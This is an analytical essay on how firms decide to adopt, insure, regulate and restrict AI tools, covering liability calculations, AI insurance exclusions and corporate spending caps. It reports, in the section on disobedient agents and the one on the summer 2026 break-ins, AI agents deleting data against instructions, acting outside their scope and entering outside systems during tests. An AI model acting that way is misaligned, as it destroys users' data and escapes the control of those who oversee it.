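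The worry may not be very strong, either. Michelman (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night* that BCG's research on chief executives' stress did not find AI to be a primary cause.

Career concerns could still favour adoption because of how others assign blame. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers copy one another partly because a mistake does less harm to a reputation when many others make it too. A bank's chief executive can blame the technology if an AI project fails along with everyone else's, but has to explain alone why the bank stayed out if its rivals prosper. Slow returns add to this incentive to adopt, because some of the executives who approve AI spending will have left by the time it is due to pay off. *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that large firms are increasing that spending despite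 a payback period of five to six years.

This reasoning is plausible but largely untested for AI. Comparing how often boards dismiss chief executives after failed AI projects and after slow adoption would test it better than asking chief executives about their fears.

### A sound bet or herd behaviour

Spending on AI before it produces results can be rational. Suppose a firm could spend $100,000 this year on training staff and cleaning up its data. It sees a 40% chance that AI tools will become good enough for its work next year, and if they do, starting early would earn it an extra $300,000. The expected gain is $120,000, so the firm should spend the money, even though it will probably lose it. If the chance were 30%, the expected gain would be $90,000 and the firm should wait.

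Fast progress can also be a reason to wait, because next year's tools may be cheaper and need less training. Early spending is easier to justify on things that stay useful when the tool changes, such as clean data and staff who know how to check AI output, than on a long contract for today's product.

AI tools are becoming more useful to firms. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. So a disappointing trial from 2024 is weak evidence of how well AI would do the same task now. But the share reporting any effect on profit did not rise over that year, and about 20% said running costs had limited their use of AI.

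Both explanations fit rising budgets and flat profits. Researchers would need to follow individual firms to tell them apart.

| What to observe | A sound bet | Herd behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| When firms buy | After their own trials succeed | After rivals announce purchases, whatever the trials found |
| What follows a failed trial | The firm cuts or redirects spending | Spending continues unchanged |
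| Where the money goes | Tasks that AI does well | Similar budgets at firms with very different work |
| Whether forecasts come true | Gains arrive roughly on time | Firms keep postponing the expected gains |

The evidence that companies imitate one another's AI spending is mixed. Energy companies and utilities in BCG's survey planned to triple their AI spending, from 0.6% to 1.9% of revenue, nearly matching financial institutions at 2.0%. Finance chiefs in Baslandze and colleagues' study expected the largest gains in finance and other highly skilled services, so the near-equal budgets look a little like imitation. However, industrial and real estate companies planned to go only from 0.7% to 0.8%, a smaller increase than we would expect if companies everywhere were rushing to copy one another.

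The herd explanation also fits managers' moods poorly. In the Wharton survey, daily use of AI among managers and more senior leaders rose from 46% to 62% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell by eight points to 51% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*). Optimism held steady at 59%. People caught up in a craze would probably have become more excited as use spread. These managers seem to be learning what the tools can and cannot do, although different people answered each wave of the survey.

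British finance chiefs, by contrast, have become more optimistic about AI. The Next Web's *UK finance chiefs are warming to AI* reports that 73% were optimistic in July 2026, up from 59% at the end of 2025 and 39% two years before that. Deloitte polled only 58 of them, so the rise from 59% could be chance, but the rise from 39% is probably too large for that. Optimism is growing among the people who control budgets, while evidence of profit from AI remains limited.

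An experiment like Menkhoff's could measure more directly how much executives imitate their rivals. Researchers would tell some executives only about AI's productivity gains and others only about its spread among their rivals, then track what each group buys. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year, which should show whether firms get the gains their executives forecast.

For many firms, it hardly matters which of the two explanations is right, because the sums are small. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, median expected spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000 and median revenue was $46 million, so even if imitation prompted the purchase, it was a cheap experiment. Average spending across that sample was about 0.24% of average revenue, far below BCG's 1.7%. BCG surveyed larger companies and counted infrastructure, data work, training and outside partners as AI investment,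 so its figure covers more ambitious projects.

Those larger projects need a condition for stopping. BCG reports that 94% of organisations would keep investing in AI even if it didn't pay off within a year, while 6% planned to pull back. The 94% includes everyone who chose "stay the course/make strategic changes", and a strategic change could mean dropping a failed tool. BCG did not ask what result would make a company stop. A firm that sets that threshold before it starts, and gives someone the authority to enforce it, knows in advance when it will end a failing project.

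## How executives weigh the risks

A firm deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, or when to drop it, has to choose which possible losses to count. Executives mostly name losses to their own firm, such as stolen data, fines and failed projects. When they mention harm to customers or the public, it is usually as a possible cause of lawsuits or bad publicity.

### The risks executives name

In the April survey for Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), 90% of the 200 executives considered data risks a material risk of adopting AI, and 56% ranked them first. But 35% expected regulatory or legal risks to be their main concern in two to three years, and 32% expected execution risks (roughly, projects that fail to deliver) to be.

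"Data risks" covers privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination. Encryption can protect a client's file from thieves, but it can't stop a biased lending tool from turning down a qualified applicant. An executive who worries only about hackers and one who worries only about bias would give the same answer, so the 56% figure for data risks doesn't show how many executives think about discrimination. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations worried about cybersecurity and privacy, which suggests that these two make up much of the category.

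The insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) sorts the AI risks its respondents named into operational, legal and reputational risks. It lists biased decisions about customers or employees under reputation, as a cause of brand damage, so on that view a biased rejection does not harm the firm if the applicant never complains.

Morgan Stanley's respondents, many of them in commercial roles, also put data risks first, so these rankings may not just reflect who answers the surveys. Respondents' jobs could still have some influence, because security staff can be expected to rank security high. A McKinsey and Stanford survey of nearly 500 respondents, summarised by the bank MUFG (2026), found that technology, information security and compliance departments mostly run AI governance.

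About half of the companies PwC surveyed have no formal approach to AI risk, so the manager who proposes a tool may largely decide which risks to mention. Formal approaches can also have gaps. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 41% of respondents said their company had a complete inventory of its AI models with a named owner for each, and the same share said it had fully set up formal testing. Without a complete inventory, a firm can't work out how many of its tools could harm a customer.

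### Disobedient agents and severe harm

An AI agent can also act against its user's instructions. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the chartered accountants' association ICAEW, describes two cases. In the first, the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's data, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, watched but could not stop it. In the second, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. In both cases, the instructions were only guidelines and could not block the deletion.

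Enterprise Management Associates surveyed technical leaders about AI agents exceeding their intended scope, on behalf of Cequence Security, a vendor with an interest in the answer. According to SC Media's *65% of enterprises see AI agents acting outside of scope*, 65% of respondents had seen this happen, 29% reported tangible consequences, and only about 32% could detect and contain such actions within minutes. The sample was 202 technology and security leaders (Khumalo, 2026, *Two thirds of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope*).

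Chief information and technology officers surveyed by IBM reported an average of 54 incidents a year involving AI agents that a person had to correct, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. About nine of the 54 took more than four hours to contain. IBM counted any unintended or harmful event, so many of these were probably ordinary errors rather than breaches of an instruction.

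Non-technical executives seem to be asked such questions much less often. Morgan Stanley's published results have no separate figure for agents that act against instructions or for severe harm to people outside the firm. Allianz's categories come closer, but they list "failed or misaligned systems" alongside business interruption and treat harmful outcomes as a source of liability. CNN reported that 42% of chief executives polled at a Yale summit in 2023 thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years, but the question was about AI in general, not the tools their own firms were buying.

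It is therefore hard to tell whether executives have judged severe harm from their own tools to be unlikely or have not considered it. A survey could ask them to describe the worst thing one of their AI tools could do to an outsider and to say whether anyone at the firm had estimated the chance of it.

### Whose losses count

Even an executive who estimates every risk correctly can make a decision that does more harm than good. Suppose a tool would earn a firm $2m next year but has a 5% chance of a serious failure. That failure would cost the firm $20m and outsiders $60m, and the firm would not have to compensate them.

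The firm's expected loss is $1m (5% of $20m), so it adopts the tool and expects to come out $1m ahead. But the expected loss to everyone, including the firm, is $4m (5% of $80m), so adoption does $2m of net harm.

Now suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. It would reduce the firm's expected loss by $0.8m (4% of $20m) and everyone's combined expected loss by $3.2m (4% of $80m). If the safeguard costs $1.5m, the firm declines to buy it, even though the combined benefit is more than twice the cost.

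| Choice | Expected result for the firm | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 0 |
| Tool without the safeguard | +$1.0m | −$2.0m |
| Tool with the safeguard at $1.5m | +$0.3m | −$0.3m |
| Tool with the safeguard at $1.0m | +$0.8m | +$0.2m |

At $1.5m, the safeguard greatly reduces the harm but doesn't make the tool worth having, so the best choice for everyone is to do without the tool. The tool is worthwhile only if the safeguard costs less than $1.2m. Even if the safeguard cost $1m, the firm would still choose the tool without it, because that leaves the firm $0.2m better off.

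The example leaves out any benefit to outsiders. If customers gained $2m from faster service, the tool without the safeguard would break even for everyone. It also assumes that the firm knows the chance of failure, which few firms do for a new tool. A firm that believed the chance was already 1% would see even less reason to pay for protection.

### Liability and regulation

Liability makes the firm pay for harm to others. If the firm had to cover the full $60m, its own calculation would match the last column of the table. It would refuse the tool if the safeguard cost $1.5m, but adopt both the tool and the safeguard at $1m.

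Firms rarely expect to pay in full, because victims may not know that AI harmed them or may be unable to prove it. Let *s* be the share of outsiders' losses that the firm expects to pay. The safeguard is then worth this much to the firm:

0.04 × ($20m + *s* × $60m)

That exceeds $1m once *s* passes about 8%, so even weak liability would get the firm to buy the cheaper safeguard. The firm would buy the $1.5m safeguard only once *s* passes 29%, and it would give up the tool above 50%.

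Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has stopped defendants from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI's autonomy, as Hancock explains in *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*. The change may be small. Hancock's law firm, Baker Botts, thinks courts were likely to reach the same conclusion anyway, and a claimant still has to show that the defendant was at fault or otherwise liable.

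Liability also works better on firms that can reduce the risk. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model whether the developer or the operator should pay when a system's false output causes harm. They find that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. A bank that cannot alter a model can still check the letters the model drafts, but it has no way to prevent some failures. Vendors' liability caps often leave the bank to pay for those too.

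A firm also can't pay more in damages than it has. If the firm in the example had only $22m of assets, the safeguard would save it at most $0.88m, so it wouldn't spend $1m on the safeguard even under full liability. Chen finds more generally that when AI could cause extreme harm, regulations that limit the risk can work better than liability.

A regulator can require the safeguard or fine firms that lack it. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €35m or 7% of global annual revenue, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). An executive has to multiply the fine by the chance of receiving it. The $1.5m safeguard costs the firm in the example $0.7m more than it saves, so buying it makes financial sense only if the expected fine exceeds $0.7m. A 10% chance of a $10m fine is enough, but a 2% chance of a $30m fine isn't. Regulators can also require the wrong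 measure, since a firm forced to buy the safeguard would still be using a tool that does slight net harm.

### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance can undo the effect of liability. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Suppose the firm is fully liable for the $60m, but its policy covers such claims and its insurer ignores AI when setting the premium. The insurer pays the victims, so a failure again costs the firm only its own $20m, and it adopts the tool without the safeguard.

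American insurers are preparing to remove cover for AI-related claims. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley wrote for several types of policy, including those that protect directors and officers. This exclusion extends to the insured's own AI policies and procedures, so executives could lose cover for claims about how they governed AI.

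Insurers worry that AI failures will happen together. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, which turns one fault into thousands of claims. One fault can also affect many firms at once if they rely on the same few models. An insurer with 100 clients like the firm in the example, each with a 5% chance of a $60m claim each year, would expect about five claims a year, or $300m, if the failures were independent. If all the clients ran on one model and failed together, it would pay nothing in most years and $6bn in about one year in twenty. The average is the same, but the insurer might not survive a $6bn year.

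State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 exclusion records in state filings up to July 31, of which 2,369 were in force.

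However, a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. The later article *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same 2,369 records, but they do not support its headline because one record may apply to many policies or to none. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. Competition may discourage some insurers from using them, since a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell to a firm that uses it everywhere.

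When an insurance policy excludes AI, the exclusion may be broad. If a builder uses AI for one cost estimate, the policy could exclude a later claim on the whole project, because the wording requires only a connection to AI. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

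If the insurance policy excludes the loss, the firm must count the $60m in its own calculation again. The table assumes full liability and a $1m safeguard, and it leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Insurance | Result without the safeguard | Result with the safeguard | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cover, premium ignores AI | +$1.0m | +$0.8m | Adopts without the safeguard |
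| AI excluded, and the firm knows | −$2.0m | +$0.2m | Adopts with the safeguard |
| AI excluded, but the firm hasn't noticed | +$1.0m (it believes) | +$0.8m (it believes) | Adopts without the safeguard |
| AI covered, premium depends on the safeguard | −$2.0m | +$0.2m | Adopts with the safeguard |

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That is probably too strong for most office uses of AI. Firms adopted chatbots without asking their insurers, and an exclusion an executive has never read will not change the decision to adopt AI. The exclusion will matter when a claim arrives, because the insurer will not pay, and if the firm cannot pay either, the victims bear the loss.

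Insurance cover that depends on safeguards would avoid this problem. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, recommends that insurers require good risk management in return for full cover, as they already do in cybersecurity. In the example, the insurer would charge $3m without the safeguard and $0.6m with it. The firm would buy the safeguard, and the insurer would pay the victims if it failed.

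A few insurers have started to do something similar. Beazley asks about AI governance before it offers cover, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, according to CSIS. But these specialist policies cover at most $25m to $50m per client, less than the $60m in the example. Other insurers offer even narrower cover. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, and that Chubb excludes events that could cause widespread incidents at once. British insurers appear more willing to include AI in ordinary policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

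The main obstacle is that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the controls those clients describe exist, so insurers can't tell which clients deserve a lower premium.

### How managers react to regulation

The most direct evidence on how regulation changes managers' plans comes from an experiment that Cuéllar and colleagues ran in August 2019, before ChatGPT, when business AI mostly meant prediction and image recognition. They published it online in 2022. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper by the same team, describes the design. The sample was 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at firms with at least 50 employees.

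Every manager first read that early adopters were benefiting from AI. The control group then read a general reminder to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The others read one of four messages about regulation instead.

| Message | Business processes in which managers would adopt AI | Share of the AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law that would make firms disclose how their AI works and what it does | Down 0.55, or about 16% | Up 3.0 points |
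| The approach of their industry's regulator | Down, but not significantly | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Down by at least as much as for the general law | Up 2.7 points |
| California's data privacy law | Down, significantly only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms | No effect |

The extra money for strategy came mostly from the budgets for staff training and AI products, and the total AI budget did not change significantly. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think". That is a generous reading, because strategy money could pay for a careful risk assessment or for a set of slides, and cutting training could make it harder for staff to catch errors.

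Perhaps the most useful result is that the message about existing law, which announced nothing new, reduced intended adoption at least as much as the proposed law did. Many managers had apparently left out risks their firms already faced, which in the example means treating *s* as close to zero. A short paragraph was enough to correct them, and a general counsel could do the same at little cost.

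The weak result for industry regulators is harder to interpret because it averages responses to three different messages. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration aimed to approve AI products before sale, and retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would likely require disclosure. Transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, which gave them no reason to adopt less. The average is therefore poor evidence that industry rules deter adoption less than general ones do.

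All four messages led managers to rate safety as more important, but none raised their ratings of layoffs and other labour issues. Brookings suggests that managers respond more to concrete problems they can measure, yet layoffs are easy to count. A simpler explanation is that no message was about layoffs, and only the one on existing law mentioned employment.

The experiment measured only intentions, and nobody appears to have repeated it with generative AI. The closest later evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies. It finds that staff who work on responsible AI often cite current or expected regulation to win funding, and that this works especially well in firms with established legal and compliance departments. This fits the shift towards strategy spending in the experiment, but the evidence comes largely from the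 staff who asked for the money.

Executives may also welcome rules that would make them more cautious. Around November 2023, Kislaya Prasad of the University of Maryland surveyed 885 American executives and middle managers. About 75% supported requiring firms to disclose their use of AI, and a similar share supported outside audits for bias, according to Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*. About 72% supported requiring firms to explain automated decisions.

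Executives commit to nothing by supporting a rule in a survey, so these figures probably overstate how many would welcome the bill. The support could still be sincere, even among executives whose firms do none of these things voluntarily. A firm that buys the $1.5m safeguard on its own gives up $0.7m that its rivals keep, but a law requiring every firm to buy it would remove that disadvantage.

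## When and why firms restrict AI

Executives rank data risks first when researchers ask them, but most of the restrictions that journalists uncovered in 2026 were meant to save money. Leaks may make cost-saving restrictions look more common than they are, because employees have little reason to complain to a reporter when a firm rejects a risky tool before anyone has used it.

### The bans of 2023 and what replaced them

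Most early restrictions concerned confidential data. Samsung's ban in May 2023 followed a leak of source code, but some firms acted before anything had gone wrong. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 as part of its normal controls on outside software, according to press reports at the time. By March, Coinspeaker's *Goldman Sachs Reportedly Testing AI despite Recent Pushback in Banking Sector* (2023) described a crackdown on ChatGPT among banks. Goldman was already testing generative AI to help its developers write code, which shows that a bank could still want to use the technology even if it distrusted the public chatbot.

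The main worry was that text typed into a public chatbot leaves the firm's control. Goldman responded with an in-house assistant. Nearly a quarter of its workforce took part in tests that lasted over a year, according to Fortune (2025), and the bank keeps the language models behind a firewall so that sensitive data stays inside. JPMorgan has gone further and now lets some staff spend up to $2,000 a month on Claude Code, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026), citing Business Insider.

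A firewall helps keep data inside a firm but doesn't protect against wrong answers, large bills or an agent that deletes files, so firms that lifted their bans still needed other limits.

### Triggers and forms

| Trigger | Case | Form of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Samsung, May 2023 | Ban on ChatGPT and similar tools |
| Risk and productivity | Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Role limit on coding agents |
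| Cost | Citi, June 2026 | Model limit that removes the most expensive models |
| Cost | Apple and Salesforce, late 2026 | Spending caps for individuals |
| Contract terms | Goldman Sachs in Hong Kong, spring 2026 | Ban on one developer's models in one office |
| Government order | Anthropic's customers, June 2026 | Withdrawal of two models by the developer |
| Doubtful results | Uber, first half of 2026 | Spending cap on coding agents |
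| Scattered, unapproved use | Tesla, first half of 2026 | Approved list of models, followed by a spending cap |

These are mostly the reasons firms gave, and several may apply at once. Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong could use Claude through an internal platform until spring 2026. The bank removed it after consulting Anthropic and taking a strict view of their contract, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says* (2026). A day later, Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says* linked the removal to banks' growing concern about data security and cyber risks. The contract may have been the immediate reason for the removal, and security concerns may have led the bank to read it more closely.

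Sometimes a firm has no say in whether it can use a model. On June 12, 2026, a White House directive barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, Anthropic restored them on July 1, so a customer that had built a process around either model went without it for almost three weeks.

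Meta restricts AI for a more unusual reason, the fear of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Meta wants to replace Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with its own tools, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build a competitor, so a careless engineer could put Meta in breach of contract. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes strict limits on how engineers in one division may use the outside products.

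When a firm restricts AI, it is hard to tell whether the reason is poor results or cost. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a senior Uber executive called AI's productivity gains unclear given its expense, and that the company soon capped spending at $1,500 a month. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the cap applies to each tool separately and covers only coding agents. He calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. An executive who thought the tools useless would be unlikely to allow that much, so the cap looks more like budget control than a judgement on quality.

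Executives had created some of the demand themselves. Developers measure and bill AI use in tokens, or small chunks of text, and Amazon had a leaderboard that ranked staff by how many they used. Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Landymore notes that a single employee at one business spent more than $150,000 on AI in a month. Amazon and Meta have since dropped their leaderboards. Bratton and Holmes report in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives* that the new limits extend beyond software companies to the telecoms company AT&T and the retailer Walmart.

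### Goldman Sachs limits coding agents by role

In July 2026, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, was still praising non-technical staff who built rough software with AI and passed it to engineers to finish. Three months later, the bank limited coding agents by role, to strats and engineers. 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026) puts the number of engineers at about 12,000.

It is unclear which executive made the decision. Goldman spokesman Nick Carcaterra said the bank tests AI tools in different departments and considers productivity and risk management before deciding who keeps them, 凤凰网 reports. Traders and bankers kept the in-house assistant, which works with documents, drafts text and analyses data. But they have no internal replacement for the coding agents, and their work has slowed again, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*.

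Cornelißen rightly calls the bank's explanation thin and suspects that the real problem lies in rules and training. Still, the restriction makes some sense. Suppose a trader asks an agent to build a model of the desk's positions, and the program runs smoothly but counts one trade twice. A trader who can't read code would see only a plausible number, while an engineer might catch the error by reading the code.

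Job title is a crude measure of that ability, since some traders program well. The arrangement Argenti praised in July also dealt with the problem, at least for software that reached an engineer. Too much software may never have reached one, which would explain the change.

Goldman enforces the limit by withdrawing access, so it doesn't rely on traders to comply. This also stops traders from using the tool for harmless work, such as making a chart.

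### Citi switches off the most expensive models

In 2026, many AI suppliers switched their business customers from flat fees to usage-based pricing, and some bills rose steeply. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, which draws on leaked messages and internal dashboards, describes one case where AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month.

Citi's billing changed in June. On June 24 the bank disabled Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to Nolan's (2026) summary of the leaks in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*. Citi told staff by email that these models used far more credits per interaction than others and had been "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption". It is unclear who at the bank made the decision.

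Citi staff could still use the cheaper models. The bank recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and writing code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for planning the structure of software systems.

Citi first asked staff to choose less powerful models unless they really needed the best. Employees had little reason to comply because the whole bank drew on one pool of tokens. Someone who switched to a cheaper model saved the bank money but got a weaker answer and no larger token allowance. Citi then switched off the strongest models, even for employees with hard problems.

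Other firms have tried to match the model to the task. Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer at the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, told Fortune (2026) that relatively cheap models were often good enough for the systems the company builds. Microsoft made a cheaper model the default and gave each division a token budget, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. A cheaper default saves money on routine questions and still lets people select the better model when they have a reason to, but it saves less if they select the better model out of habit.

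### Apple and Salesforce cap individual spending

In October 2026, Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200. It plans to lower the limit for some teams to as little as $100, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), which cites unnamed people with knowledge of the change. Apple lowered the limit to reduce spending, but still wants its staff to use more AI in their work. A limit of $200 a day comes to $4,200 over a month of 21 working days. It is unclear who set the limit, or whether an engineer who reaches it loses access or can ask for more.

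Salesforce, which sells business software, has much lower limits and a detailed procedure for exceeding them. Its chief operating officer, Miguel Milano, announced them in a memo to sales, customer success and services staff. He wrote that some people had been spending thousands of dollars a month.

| Role | Monthly limit | With a second-line manager's approval | With a case for the return on the money |
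|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sales | $1,000 | Up to $1,200 | Up to $3,000 |
| Technical customer success and services | $500 | Up to $600 | Up to $1,500 |
| Non-technical sales | $100 | Up to $120 | Up to $300 |

Anyone who wants still more needs approval from the head of their organisation and from finance. The tools stay available, and staff get a Slack message as they approach their limit.

Because each step is a multiple of the limit, employees with low limits need senior approval for small sums. A technical salesperson can spend $1,000 without asking anyone, while a non-technical colleague who needs $310 must ask a senior executive, whose time could easily cost more than the tokens.

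Milano's evidence for the policy is that a pilot team was well under budget by the second month "with no drop in output". This evidence is weak because it comes from one team, and the executive who reported it was also imposing the limits. Milano also told staff that even heavy users typically spend less than $100 a month. If so, a limit of $500 or $1,000 would not have constrained most of them.

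A spokesperson told Business Insider that Salesforce has no companywide budgets for individuals and leaves the matter to team leaders. This is consistent with the memo, which covers only three organisations within the company. Most of Salesforce's AI spending is probably outside those three. Business of GTM reported that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, expected to spend about $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mostly for coding.

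### Are cost limits firmer than safety rules?

Spending limits are easy to check because the supplier already counts tokens for billing. Tesla ranked staff by token use on internal dashboards before it set a limit of $200 a week. According to Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok*, the company spent months introducing approved models and formal security policies before the cap took effect on July 6.

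Metering isn't enough, however. Citi could see from its bill exactly which models were expensive, but at first it responded only with a request. Metering also has to be detailed enough. In countries where Salesforce has works councils (bodies that represent employees), managers see only a group's combined spending and can't identify who exceeded a limit.

A firm can also enforce a rule strictly without metering usage. Whether its motive is safety or cost, it can use software to control who may open a tool and which models the tool offers. Goldman limits access to Claude Code by role, for reasons of risk as well as productivity, and a trader without a login can't use it.

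Rules about what employees do inside an approved AI tool are hard to enforce. Suppose a bank employee pastes a confidential client file of 30,000 tokens into a model that costs $5 per million tokens. The bank pays 15 cents, so a spending report would not reveal the breach, even if it were the most serious of the year. Software can search prompts for account numbers, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph about a merger is secret.

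Cost limits are easier to enforce than rules about content, but they can also discourage caution. Tesla's $200 weekly cap on AI use does not apply to beta versions of products from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla to Impose $200 Weekly Limit on AI Usage, Exempts Beta Versions*. An engineer who has used up the $200 then has a reason to switch to unfinished software. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to save money and promote xAI, but it would be strange in a safety policy.

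### After the break-ins of summer 2026

The independent evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. An executive might well respond by limiting agents at work, but it is not known whether any firm did so because of these incidents.

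Banks became stricter in the following weeks. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned in October about "rogue agents", and Bank of America has been limiting agents' access to customers' deposits, according to 商傳媒. Citi followed JPMorgan in barring agents from logging into customer accounts or making transactions on its digital banking platforms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Citi bans AI agents from customer accounts, closing a key fintech door* (2026).

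商傳媒 also reports Dimon as saying that JPMorgan doesn't allow outside agents within the bank. But the bank has a budget for Claude Code, which is an outside agent, so the narrower version, that JPMorgan keeps agents out of customer accounts, seems more likely. If so, the rule covers software that customers and financial startups send to the bank, and staff can still use agents for their own work.

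The timing is consistent with banks reacting to the break-ins, but they had other reasons to act. A bank may have to refund a payment that an agent made by mistake, and keeping startups' agents out protects its direct relationship with customers. Goldman's role limit also came in October, but the bank had already begun to restrict AI tools in Hong Kong in the spring. Minutes showing that a risk committee discussed the break-ins before changing a rule would be much better evidence than the order of events.

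### Use that firms cannot see

Employees may secretly keep using AI tools that their firm has banned. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to doing so. TechRadar, which published the article, tagged it with the name of PagerDuty, a software vendor, which suggests but doesn't prove that PagerDuty was behind the survey.

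Earlier surveys also have sponsors with something to sell. In their 2024 Work Trend Index, Microsoft and LinkedIn reported that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI tools that firms can approve instead. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which advises companies on AI governance, found that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

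These percentages shouldn't be added together or treated as a trend, because they measure different behaviour. An employee who uses their own chatbot at a firm with no AI policy isn't evading a restriction, and neither is one who hides their use of an approved assistant from a manager, perhaps for fear of looking lazy. Only the question about banned tools comes close to measuring evasion, and employees answering it may be mistaken about what their firm prohibits.

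Estimates of how many employees use banned AI tools may be too low or too high. Employees have a reason to deny breaking a rule, which would make the true figure higher. A vendor can inflate the estimate by counting anyone who has used a banned tool once, even for something unrelated to work. A security team would find it more useful to know how often employees put confidential material into unapproved tools.

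None of these surveys can show whether a ban works, because they don't compare the same workforce with and without one. A hypothetical example shows why that comparison matters. At a firm of 1,000 people, 600 use a public chatbot and each pastes in two confidential documents a month, or 1,200 in total. The firm's network logs record 900 of them. The firm then bans the chatbot, and 400 people stop using it. The other 200 switch to their own phones and still paste in a total of 400 documents a month.

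After the ban, the firm exposes 400 documents a month, down from 1,200. But none of them appear in its logs, so the number it can't see has risen from 300 to 400. An executive who looks only at the logs would think the ban had solved the problem, while one who reads that 20% of staff use a banned tool might think it had failed. Researchers could test the effect of a ban by comparing offices that introduce it at different times, using anonymous surveys to cover use on personal phones.

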